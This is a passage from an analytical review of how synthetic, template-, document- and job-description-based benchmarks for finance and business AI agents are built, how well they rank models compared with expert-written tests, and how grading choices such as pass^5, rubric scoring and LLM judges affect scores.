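| | Textbooks | Flu vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Units buyers want | 100 − 2*P* | 900 − 5*P* |
| Units sellers offer | 10 + *P* | 300 + 10*P* |
| Price | (100 − 10) ÷ (2 + 1) = $30 | (900 − 300) ÷ (5 + 10) = $40 |
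| Units sold | 40 | 700 |

A model that had memorised "$30" would get the second question wrong. But some sets of numbers don't make sense. If buyers want 60 − 3*P* units and sellers offer 90 + 2*P*, the formula gives a price of −$6. Raman and colleagues therefore restricted the random numbers, for instance to keep equilibrium prices positive.

The rewriting can also break a question. If GPT-4o changed "price" to "price before sales tax", the program would still use the old formula, so the answer key would be wrong. Raman and colleagues checked 500 of the final templates for each element and found 99.88% valid. This is a very good rate, but each remaining bad template produces 20 bad questions.

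A correct answer key doesn't guarantee that a question tests the intended skill. In one STEER-ME item, a company's owner must choose which of four investments maximises profit. A model can calculate the profit for each option and pick the highest, without solving for the best investment. Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers to such questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in every one the model had done this. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models are now old, but any model can use this shortcut.

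The setting of that item is also thin. The company makes "premium leather wallets" and sells them for 3.64 each.

#### Sound formulas, strange numbers

In *RusFinChain*, Arabov (2026) used 860 templates to produce 5,280 finance questions in Russian. Finance experts reviewed all the templates, about half of which came from a textbook. Nobody inspected the finished questions one by one, but Arabov argues that they are guaranteed to be mathematically sound because their templates are correct.

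Some of the paper's examples cast doubt on this. In one, a man invests 50,000 rubles for two years at 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly. The printed answer is 58,123.45 rubles, but the printed formula, 50,000 × 1.01875⁸, gives 58,011.08. In another, the shares of a portfolio add up to 101% and imply a return of 9.34%, but the answer key gives 9.27%, perhaps because the program used unrounded shares. Both errors are within the 5% tolerance for final answers.

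A third example has a more basic problem, because its prices look wrong. It concerns a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The share trades at 115.19 rubles, the fixed price is 73.51 and the option costs 33.33. If the option can be used immediately, anyone could buy it, use it and sell the share for a profit of 8.35 rubles, so a real market would quickly correct the price. The question is how much the option is worth beyond the gain from using it now. The calculation gives a negative number, which the answer key replaces with 0. A good analyst would point out the problem with the prices, but would get no credit for it.

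Arabov also acknowledges that the questions mainly test whether a model can apply known formulas, leave out strategy and qualitative judgement, and lack the ambiguity, jargon and incomplete information of real financial documents.

### Questions from documents

Published texts can supply more varied and realistic material for questions than a formula can. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced 14,855 questions for *BizCompass*. Of these, 6,406 draw on articles from economics, finance, statistics and operations-management journals, and the rest draw on practical textbooks, business documents and older benchmarks.

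For the journal articles, the process has seven steps:

1. Software converts the PDF to text and removes figures, references and other material that the questions don't need.
2. A language model picks out the main equations, claims and tables.
3. It drafts a question that combines several of these.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole article and copies the passage that answers the question, along with any necessary background.
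5. The pipeline arranges the material into a self-contained problem.
6. It scores the problem on depth of reasoning, use of several pieces of evidence, and closeness to the article's main point, and drops those with low scores.
7. It turns suitable problems into multiple-choice questions, with wrong options based on common mistakes.

Hao and colleagues split up the work because models that wrote a question in one go often left out necessary conditions or gave answers that nobody could trace to the text.

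An error in an early step can still pass through all the later ones. Suppose an article reports that a payroll tax changed hiring by −0.12, and the PDF conversion loses the minus sign. Gemini copies "0.12" exactly, so the number passes a check against the converted text, and the answer key becomes "hiring rose". The pipeline might add "hiring fell" as a wrong option, because flipped signs are on the list of common mistakes. A model that correctly predicts the tax's effect would choose "hiring fell" and be marked wrong.

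EconCausal reduces the risk of misreading a paper by reading it repeatedly, while BizCompass relies more on people. At least two experts reviewed every BizCompass question, and the team discarded any that the experts couldn't agree on. But the experts rated qualities such as clarity, difficulty and realism, not whether the answer key was correct.

The reviewers would also have had little time to check the answer keys. Each reviewer of the journal questions had about 400 to review in two weeks, or 40 per working day. Experts in the study by Islam and colleagues needed about 24 minutes to solve and inspect one question, so 40 would take 16 hours. The BizCompass review is therefore decent evidence that the questions are clear and relevant, but weak evidence that the answer keys are right.

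#### Writing the solution first

Islam and colleagues tried to make the answer keys more reliable by generating the solution before the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a textbook chapter to build a chain of reasoning steps that led to an answer, then wrote a question to fit it. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps, which is easier than solving a problem from scratch, and sent faulty questions back for repair.

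A finance PhD student then solved 102 randomly chosen finance questions and found no wrong answer keys, a result still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two well-known tests that people compiled. The student also checked 73 finance questions on which at least one of two leading models had disagreed with the key, since a strong model will often disagree with a wrong key, and found one error.

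Experts spent 118 hours inspecting the questions, including the machine-learning ones. Their time must have been worth far more than the $515 it cost to generate the questions, so synthetic questions are cheap mainly when nobody checks the answers.

### Exams from job descriptions

Formulas and textbooks cover what people teach, which may differ from what people do at work. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025), a working paper for the US think tank Brookings, instead starts from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. It uses 2,058 core tasks from business, finance, management, computing and mathematical occupations.

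Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which tasks a model could do remotely with only text and data, and without tools. About 7% qualified, or 149 tasks. For each one, a language model wrote instructions, made-up materials (such as a small dataset), an answer key and a Python program to grade submissions. Three models each tried to write exams for all 149 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam 83% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78% and o3 only 16%. In one of o3's rejected exams, meant to test fixing errors in a program, candidates had to report whether their own work had passed.

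For an exam to count as valid, the model that wrote it had to judge that it made sense and had no invented websites or missing images. The answer key also had to score at least 99% when the grading program marked it. This check shows that the key and the program agree, but not that either is right. If the model left out a tax deduction when it wrote the key, it could easily make the same mistake in the program, and the exam would still pass this check.

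#### How much did the models improve?

The leading models had median scores of 65–79%. The average rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to about 66% for those released in 2025, which looks like rapid progress at office work.

Much of the rise in scores came from models submitting answers in the required format more often. GPT-4o's submissions were invalid 49% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43%, and each invalid submission scored zero. GPT-4o often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. On average, the four 2024 models made invalid submissions on about 34% of exams, compared with 5% for the 2025 models. Counting only valid submissions, the averages would be roughly 62% and 70%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 26. This estimate is rough because the older models may have failed more often on the harder exams. Following instructions is also a useful skill at work, but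 improving at it is different from improving at financial calculations.

#### The same task, three different exams

For 13 tasks, all three models wrote a valid exam. The average scores on these depended heavily on which model was the author:

| Author of the exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8% | 55.6% | 43.4% |
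| o3 | 26.2% | 43.4% | 20.8% |

The researchers used these results to look for self-preference, meaning that a model does better on exams it wrote. They found only limited signs of it, mostly in o3. The larger problem is that Claude scored 72.5% or 26.2% on the same job tasks, depending on which model wrote the exam. A score on one such exam is therefore a poor measure of how well a model can do the task.

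The scores for individual tasks are also hard to interpret. For online merchants, models averaged 81.0% on calculating subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but 12.9% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses. The second exam may have used messier data or had an incorrect answer key, and either would make almost every model do badly.

#### What nobody has checked

The most basic missing check is for an expert to solve a random sample of the exams and compare the results with the answer keys. Another is for people who do these jobs to take the same exams, to provide a baseline for the models' scores. The researchers list both checks as future work.

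Even a correct and fair exam might not represent the job. Models averaged 93.1% on the task of keeping up with equal-employment law, but an exam can only test what a model knows about the law today, not whether it would notice a change next month. Workers in the occupation are well placed to judge such differences. A larger study based on the same government descriptions (Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) included more than 3,000 text-based tasks and over 17,000 evaluations by workers in the relevant jobs.

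### What each method can guarantee

| | Templates | Documents | Job descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | almost unlimited | limited by the supply of good texts | limited by the number of testable tasks |
| Fresh questions | new numbers, same structure | new questions, published facts | new exams and invented data |
| Controlled difficulty | partly, through the number of steps | partly, through filters | very little |
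| Exact keys | yes, if the template and numbers are sound | only if the extraction is right | no |
| Realism | low | higher, but only as good as the text | realistic tasks, invented materials |

Even templates don't fully control how difficult a question is. RusFinChain's basic questions need about two steps and its advanced ones about four. The small models that Arabov tested got 36.8% of final answers right on the basic questions and 20.7% on the advanced ones. The subject made a much bigger difference than the number of steps, with 66.0% right on financial ratios and 8.0% on loans.

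A large set of questions can also lack variety. RusFinChain's 5,280 questions come from about 860 templates, or about six questions per template, and a model that doesn't know a template's formula will probably fail all six. For measuring the range of a model's financial knowledge, the set is therefore closer to 860 questions than to 5,280.

Freshness is easier to test. Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in each question and had three leading models guess it. A model that has seen the question in training may be able to reproduce the hidden option exactly. The models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on those from three older benchmarks. This is a good sign that they hadn't memorised the new questions, although some options are easier to guess than others.

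None of the three methods guarantees that its questions are relevant to an agent's work. In all the sets described here, each question contains what the model needs, and the model answers without tools. The Brookings exams leave out about 93% of the tasks, many because they need a web browser, images or other software, which an agent might use. A template could specify a folder of conflicting files instead of a single paragraph, but someone would have to design the conflicts.

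### Hybrids

Expert review can cover different things in different hybrid sets. BizCompass and BusinessCaseBench are hybrids because experts reviewed every question, and in BusinessCaseBench people also reviewed the reference answers. RusFinChain is near the border between hybrid and synthetic because experts checked every template but not the finished questions. STEER, STEER-ME and the Brookings exams are synthetic.

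The most useful kind of review depends on where the answers come from. When questions come from a template, an expert can check all of them by checking one formula and the permitted range of numbers. When answers are extracted from documents, each one can contain an extraction error, so someone has to compare each answer with the original page. An exam written from a job description takes the most work to review, because an expert has to check the materials, the answer key and the grading program, and then decide whether the exam resembles the job.

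## Do expert and synthetic questions give the same results?

A bank that wants to choose between AI agents could have a language model write the test for a small fraction of what experts would charge. This synthetic test is useful if its questions are valid and hard enough to challenge the agents and, most importantly, if it ranks the agents in the same order as an expert-written test would. A test can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. It can rank the agents correctly even if it is far too easy, and valid questions don't guarantee a correct ranking.

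Most of the direct evidence comes from reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation. The human-written questions also often come from paid crowd workers, not experts.

### Two reading tests, rebuilt by a model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to rebuild two tests based on Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers wrote the original questions for both. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as adding, counting and comparing.

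The instructions for the crowd workers didn't work well on GPT-4 Turbo, so Gill and colleagues spent several rounds writing new ones. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions for each passage, checked them against a list of requirements, and kept the first that passed. One of the researchers then checked samples of at least 100 questions and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

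The human-written questions weren't clearly better. Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students compared original and generated questions, and judged 58.1% of the original CondaQA questions valid and 64.5% of the generated ones. For DROP, the figures were 78.1% and 81.2%. Each test had only about 30 pairs, so these differences amount to one or two questions. Still, a validity rate of 72.8% looks less alarming because the participants also rejected many of the originals.

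Gill and colleagues then removed the invalid questions and gave both versions of each test to five models:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

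Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

The gap between original and generated questions on DROP is probably exaggerated. Crowd workers had to write original questions that an older model couldn't answer, a filter the generated questions didn't go through. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removed ambiguous ones. The sample of original questions was also unusually hard. On a fuller set of DROP originals, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, only 6.6 and 3.7 points below their scores on the generated questions.

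Questions that are easier for models aren't necessarily easier for people. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students averaged 83% on their instructor's questions and 74% on ChatGPT's, even though the instructor had checked ChatGPT's questions. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found no significant difference in difficulty between human-written and generated questions in Portuguese, though the human-written ones were slightly harder and slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones. Testing generated questions on a few analysts would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the questions are hard enough for an agent.

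### How to compare two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The most common version, Spearman's, starts with the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models with no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The CondaQA scores give these ranks:

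| Model | Rank, human | Rank, generated | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Anyone who used the generated test to choose a model would have picked GPT-4o, which came last on the human-written test. On DROP, the two orders are identical, so the correlation is 1, despite the large gap in difficulty.

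Kendall's version counts pairs of models instead. Five models form ten pairs. The two CondaQA tests rank four of these pairs in the same order and six in opposite orders, so the correlation is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

With only five models, a few answers can change the correlation substantially. Judging by the percentages, the human-written CondaQA test seems to have had 116 questions. If so, GPT-4o was one correct answer behind Qwen, and two more would have put it ahead and changed Spearman's correlation from −0.3 to 0.1.

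A stricter version of the test gives somewhat better evidence that the ranking really changed. It pairs each question with four versions of the passage and credits a model only if it answers correctly for all four. Llama came first on the human-written sets with 51.2% and last on the generated ones with 36.4%. The gap is about six sets out of 44, so it could still be partly luck. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA results support this, but their DROP results don't.

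### Thirteen models and twelve datasets

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a larger comparison. The study used passages from twelve datasets that already had human-written questions. A language model listed the topics in each passage, then wrote a question on each topic, with an answer and a justification. Thirteen models answered both the human-written and the generated questions.

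With multiple-choice questions from five generators pooled, the rank correlation was 0.907. It was 0.923 for the best single generator, Llama 4 Maverick, but only 0.253 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Agreement was weaker when models had to write their own answers, with a rank correlation of 0.610 for the pooled questions and 0.852 for the best generator, Gemma 3 27B.

Majurski and Matuszek also compared the scores themselves. For the pooled multiple-choice questions, the correlation between accuracy on the two tests was 0.743. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. It would be 1 even if every model scored exactly 20 points higher on the synthetic test.

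GPT-4.1 mini was a poor question generator: it wrote very long questions, and nearly every model answered almost all of them correctly. The accuracy correlation fell to 0.276. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail steers a model towards the answer. In an invented business example, "Why did the company's interest costs rise?" would be harder than "Why did the company's interest costs rise after it replaced its fixed-rate bonds with floating-rate loans shortly before the central bank raised rates?", which is clear but contains most of its own answer.

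Most of the human-written questions in the comparison made sense only next to their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them and added wrong options. This could help explain why Maverick was the best generator of multiple-choice questions, but the results were nearly the same when two other models did the rewriting.

Majurski and Matuszek also tried to reproduce six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from free textbooks. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83, which is impressive given that nobody had matched the topics. They manually checked 120 generated questions and answers and judged 111 to be correct. One of the nine failures was an answer that stainless steel has a protective layer of chromium oxide, which is true, but the textbook's wording is only "an oxide layer". A reviewer in finance who checks an answer only against its source could also reject a correct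 one.

### Company documents

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, come closer to business use. They tested assistants that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. Two of their four datasets came from the software company Pegasystems, one on a product and one on sales, each with almost 100 real questions that users had asked. GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions for each dataset.

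The synthetic questions were fairly good at ranking search settings, such as whether the assistant should read one, five or ten passages. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.84 on a measure of word overlap in the answers. It was 0.67 on two other measures of answer quality, which is the value when two rankings of four settings differ only in the order of one pair.

The exception was a measure of whether the search put relevant passages first, for which the correlation averaged only 0.08. One passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, but human-written questions often needed more. This difference matters for financial research, where much of the difficulty is finding the right documents.

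Van Elburg and colleagues compared five language models with the search settings fixed, and the two kinds of test often ranked the models differently. Some correlations were negative, meaning that models with higher scores on one test tended to have lower scores on the other. The synthetic questions were mostly more specific than real users' questions, such as "What is a query in data connection?" GPT-4o may also have written the synthetic questions and answers in a style that suited it.

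The human tests may have had a similar bias. For the two company datasets, experts edited answers that an AI assistant had already given, so the reference answers could favour the model behind that assistant. This bias can't fully explain the disagreement, because the rankings also differed on measures that don't use a reference answer. Van Elburg and colleagues did no significance tests because they had so few models, so the disagreement is more a warning than a precise estimate.

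### When the author takes its own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, used translation to measure generator self-bias, the advantage a model has on tests it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The table gives each model's average rank, with lower numbers being better:

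| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define the bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests. For Claude, the bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. A negative number means the bias is in the model's own favour.

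Part of this bias comes from grading, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an independent program as the grader. The bias shrank from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude. Having written the test therefore seems to account for most of GPT-4.1's advantage but little of Claude's.

The bias probably arose because each model wrote similar texts even on different topics. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias is probably smaller for finance questions in English, since Xu and colleagues found that it was strongest in languages the models write poorly. However, they also found self-bias in ordinary chat tasks.

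*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, including from finance. It tests how well models judge other models' work. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, such as a company's annual report, and one of them contains a planted mistake. The model being tested has to pick the better conversation, locate the mistake and identify its type.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the main version and ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times.

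The second version had only 107 pairs, compared with 652 in the first, but chance is unlikely to have moved only the two authors. The fall to seventh is less dramatic than it sounds, because the models in third to seventh place in the main ranking were so close that their margins of error overlapped. A moderate loss of advantage could therefore move a model down several places.

The lesson from *RankJudge* is to leave the model that wrote a test out of the ranking, or to have several models write the test. Self-bias doesn't always appear, however. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from second to fourth on the CondaQA questions it had generated, and the Brookings exams showed only limited signs of self-bias.

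### Why the findings differ

| Comparison | Author of the synthetic test | What it ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 models | 1.0 |
| CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 models | −0.3 |
| Twelve datasets, multiple choice | five models | 13 models | 0.907 |
| Twelve datasets, written answers | five models | 13 models | 0.610 |
| MMLU-Pro, six subjects | gpt-oss-120b | 13 models | 0.83 |
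| Company and public documents | GPT-4o | 4 search settings | 0.84 on the best measure (Kendall) |
| Company and public documents | GPT-4o | 5 models | inconsistent, sometimes negative |

The wide range of models tested probably explains much of the agreement between the two kinds of questions. The thirteen models in Majurski and Matuszek's study ran from a small Llama to GPT-4.1, and almost any sensible test would separate those two. The results from Gill and colleagues fit the same pattern. On the human-written DROP questions, 24 points separated the best model from the worst, and the synthetic questions ranked the models in the same order. The order changed on CondaQA, where the spread was only 11 points.

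Suppose switching to synthetic questions raises or lowers each model's score by up to 3 points, on top of any change that affects all models equally. The switch could then easily reverse the order of two models that are 2 points apart, but not 20 points apart. The top ten models on Finance Agent are within four points of one another. A bank might be able to use a synthetic test to check whether a cheap model is far behind the leaders, but the test would be a poor basis for choosing among the leaders. Majurski and Matuszek also say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

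The synthetic tests worked best when each question had a short, fixed answer, and agreement was weaker when models had to write their own answers. Most business-analysis items require a written answer, and the strategy items often have several defensible answers. The same procedure also gave rank correlations from 0.253 to 0.923 depending on which model wrote the multiple-choice questions, so a good result for one synthetic test is weak evidence that another will work well.

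### What is missing in business analysis

The nearest comparison in economics is *HSSBench* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a test of picture-based questions in the humanities and social sciences. Experts wrote 974 of its economics questions and a group of AI agents wrote 459. GPT-4.1 mini answered 58.87% of the experts' questions correctly and 57.67% of the agents'. It scored higher on the agents' questions in three of the test's six subjects and lower in the other three.

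Kang and colleagues see this as evidence of similar quality, but the evidence is fairly weak. Experts had checked the agents' questions over several rounds, so these questions were hybrids. The samples are also too small to rule out a true difference of several points. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which belong to the same company's family as the model tested, so self-bias could have raised that model's scores on the agents' questions and hidden that they were harder. There are scores for only one model, so we can't check whether the two sets of questions would rank models the same way.

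For *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) started with 147 expert-written questions and answers on US rail-safety rules and had GPT-4o write thousands more. The new questions matched the experts' mix of simple recall and harder reasoning better than questions from a template-based method did. Training a search system on the new questions raised the share of expert questions for which it ranked the right passage first from 24% to 37%. But Shahgir and colleagues did not test whether the new questions rank models correctly, and questions that are good for training may not.

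A brief search found no controlled comparison of expert and synthetic questions in finance, strategy or policy analysis. *MTRAG* (2025) has both human and synthetic conversations, and some of the human ones are about finance. However, it tests how well models answer from retrieved documents over several turns, which is only a small part of an analyst's job.

The original Finance Agent benchmark would be a good starting point for a study comparing expert and synthetic questions. According to Bigeard and colleagues, a second expert checked the calculations and content of each question. Researchers could take 300 of these questions and, for each one, give the underlying filings and the category to three models from different developers. Each model would write its own question and answer key, bringing the total to 1,200 questions, including the original 300.

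Other experts would then solve all 1,200 questions without knowing who wrote them, and remove invalid ones by the same rule. This would take 336 hours and cost about $31,000 at the 16.8 minutes and $25.66 per question that Bigeard and colleagues measured for their experts. The study should not select questions because a model failed them, unless it applies the same filter to both expert and synthetic questions.

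About twenty agents would then take the test several times each, in the same harness and with the same grading method. Several should be of similar ability, because those are the hardest to rank, and none should have been trained on the questions. Results for the three models that wrote the questions, and for closely related models, would have to be reported separately from the main ranking.

The researchers would also need to know how consistently the expert questions rank agents. They could split the expert questions at random into two halves and calculate the rank correlation between agents' scores on each, then do the same for one expert half and an equally large set of synthetic questions. If the correlation were 0.85 between the expert halves and 0.83 between the expert and synthetic sets, the synthetic questions would be almost as good for ranking agents. If it were 0.98 between the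 expert halves, a correlation of 0.83 would mean the synthetic questions were considerably worse for ranking.

A strategy test would need one more step, because the rubric can matter as much as the question. Experts and models could each write a rubric for every case, including the cases the other side wrote. If the ranking changed with who wrote the rubric but not with who wrote the case, a company could let a model write the cases and pay experts only for the rubrics. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) already partly separates question writing from rubric writing. A pipeline of language models drafted the rubrics for its 70 public questions on SpaceX's IPO, and an expert reviewed each rubric against the company's filing.

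## How much do grading choices change the scores?

A benchmark's makers can change an agent's score without changing the questions. They might require five correct answers instead of one, give no credit for a nearly complete answer, or use a different judge.

### Five correct answers out of five

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced one of the strictest scores in the field. The test has 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as health-spending reports, trade statistics and project schedules. Each agent attempts every question five times, and the headline score, pass^5, counts a question as solved only if all five answers are correct. The rationale is that if an agent is right only some of the time, someone still has to check its answers, which is the work the agent was supposed to remove.

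Claude Opus 5 had the best score at launch in August 2026, with 54%. This doesn't mean that 46% of its answers were wrong. Given a pass^5 of 54%, its average accuracy (pass@1) could have been anywhere from 54% to about 88%:

- **Errors concentrated on some questions:** if it always solved 54% of the questions and never solved the others, its accuracy would be 54%.
- **Errors spread evenly:** if it had the same chance *p* of success on every question, then *p*⁵ = 0.54, so *p* = 0.54^(1/5), or about 88%.

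Its actual pass@1 was 64%, so its errors were mostly concentrated on certain questions. If it had a 64% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have got all five answers right only 11% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a pass@1 of 64%, but a pass^5 of only 41%. It solved 81% of the questions at least once, so it solved 40% only some of the time and never solved 19%. About 58% of its answers to the questions it sometimes solved must have been right. Running it twice and comparing the answers would expose some of its errors, but not the ones it makes every time.

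Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck to it. This may help explain why errors concentrate, since a model could easily misread a confusing spreadsheet the same way five times.

The scores have risen since. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra first on pass^5, the share of questions solved in all five attempts, with 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small had the best pass@1 (71.3%), and Inkling 2 Mini had the best pass@5 (91.3%), the share solved at least once in five attempts. A company that can easily check answers might do best with Inkling 2 Mini and several attempts, while one that can't should prefer Astra, though Astra still failed at least once on 37.5% of questions.

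With only 80 questions, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Four questions separated the top three models at launch, and a score of 54% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models answer the same questions.

### Every criterion or most of them

BusinessCaseBench averages 13.6 criteria per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a partial-credit score of 88.4%. If the model had an independent 88.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of them on about 19% of the questions (0.884^13.6). It actually met all of them on 49.6%.

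Part of the gap could come from differences in rubric length, because short rubrics are much easier to complete. If half the questions had 5 criteria and half had 22, the same calculation would give 30%. That is still well below 49.6%, so the omissions must be concentrated in some of the answers, which tend to miss several criteria at once, while many others are complete.

Sonnet's incomplete answers missed about three criteria on average, but they would have missed about two if omissions were independent. A reviewer who finds one omission in the agent's work can therefore expect about two more.

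Clustering also makes spot checks more useful. If an answer misses 3 of 14 necessary points, a reviewer who checks 4 of the 14 at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one omission, compared with 29% if the answer missed only one point. If half of all answers are incomplete and each of those misses three points, a spot check that finds no omissions lowers the chance that an answer is incomplete from 50% to about 25%, which is still too high for many decisions.

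Strict scoring also spreads the models out. Patel and colleagues found a gap of 6.8 points between their three main models on partial credit and 17.6 points on complete answers. Strict scoring is therefore useful when partial-credit scores are close to the maximum, but an otherwise excellent answer can fail because of one debatable criterion.

One compromise is to report near misses as well as perfect answers. Artificial Analysis does this in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark from the AI company Harvey. The rubrics have a median of 55 criteria, and the results show the share of answers that meet every criterion, the share that miss at most one, and the share that miss at most two. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, it would meet all of them 33% of the time and miss at most one 70% of the time. A reader who saw only the 33% figure could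 badly underestimate how useful the answers are.

### How well do LLM judges agree with experts?

To measure agreement between two GDPval graders, Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict *H* and an automated verdict *A*, agreement is

1 − |*H* − *A*|,

averaged over all the pieces of work. If the human prefers the model's work and the automated grader calls a tie, for example, the agreement is 0.5.

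Agreement averaged 65.7% between OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, and human experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves. Two graders who each tossed a coin would reach 50%, so the experts were only about 21 points better than chance and the automated grader about 16.

Agreement between the judge and the experts was highest on the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell apart from a professional's. This can make a judge look better than it is. If experts preferred the professional's version 90% of the time, a judge could reach 90% agreement by always choosing that version. High agreement on weak models is therefore little evidence that a judge can tell two strong models apart.

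The automated grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, because it had no internet access, could run only Python, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. The agreement figures leave out these tasks, so they apply only to tasks suited to the grader.

#### Agreement before and after seeing the judge's score

Three experienced graders scored ten BusinessCaseBench answers before seeing the judge's marks. For these answers, Patel and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 between the graders' scores and the judge's.

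The graders then reviewed the judge's scores and rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases, they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent. These figures make the judge look better than the correlation does, but they are weaker evidence because people may accept a plausible score that they would not have given themselves. The correlation has limits too, since the graders often disagreed with one another and ten answers are too few for a precise estimate.

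A judge can be unreliable on individual answers and still rank models well. Patel and colleagues used three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, to regrade three models' answers to all 615 questions. The judges ranked the models in the same order on only 35% of the questions, but all three produced the same overall ranking. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a bias shared by all three judges, such as scoring long answers too highly, would not cancel out or show up as disagreement.

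### Do judges favour their own family?

A model used as a judge may score its own answers, or those of related models, too high. This bias is separate from generator self-bias, and it is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may deserve the higher scores.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by using human scores as a measure of quality. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three people rate each one, and had the same nine models act as judges. Leaving out adjustments for the quality being rated, such as completeness, their statistical model is

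judge's score = judge's leniency + *b* × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus.

The own-work bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus applies only when a related model wrote it. Suppose *b* is 0.8, the own-work bonus is 0.25, and there is no difference in leniency. If people rate the judge's own answer 0.8 and an unrelated model's answer 0.5, the judge scores them 0.89 and 0.40. Of the 0.49 gap, 0.24 reflects better quality and 0.25 is bias.

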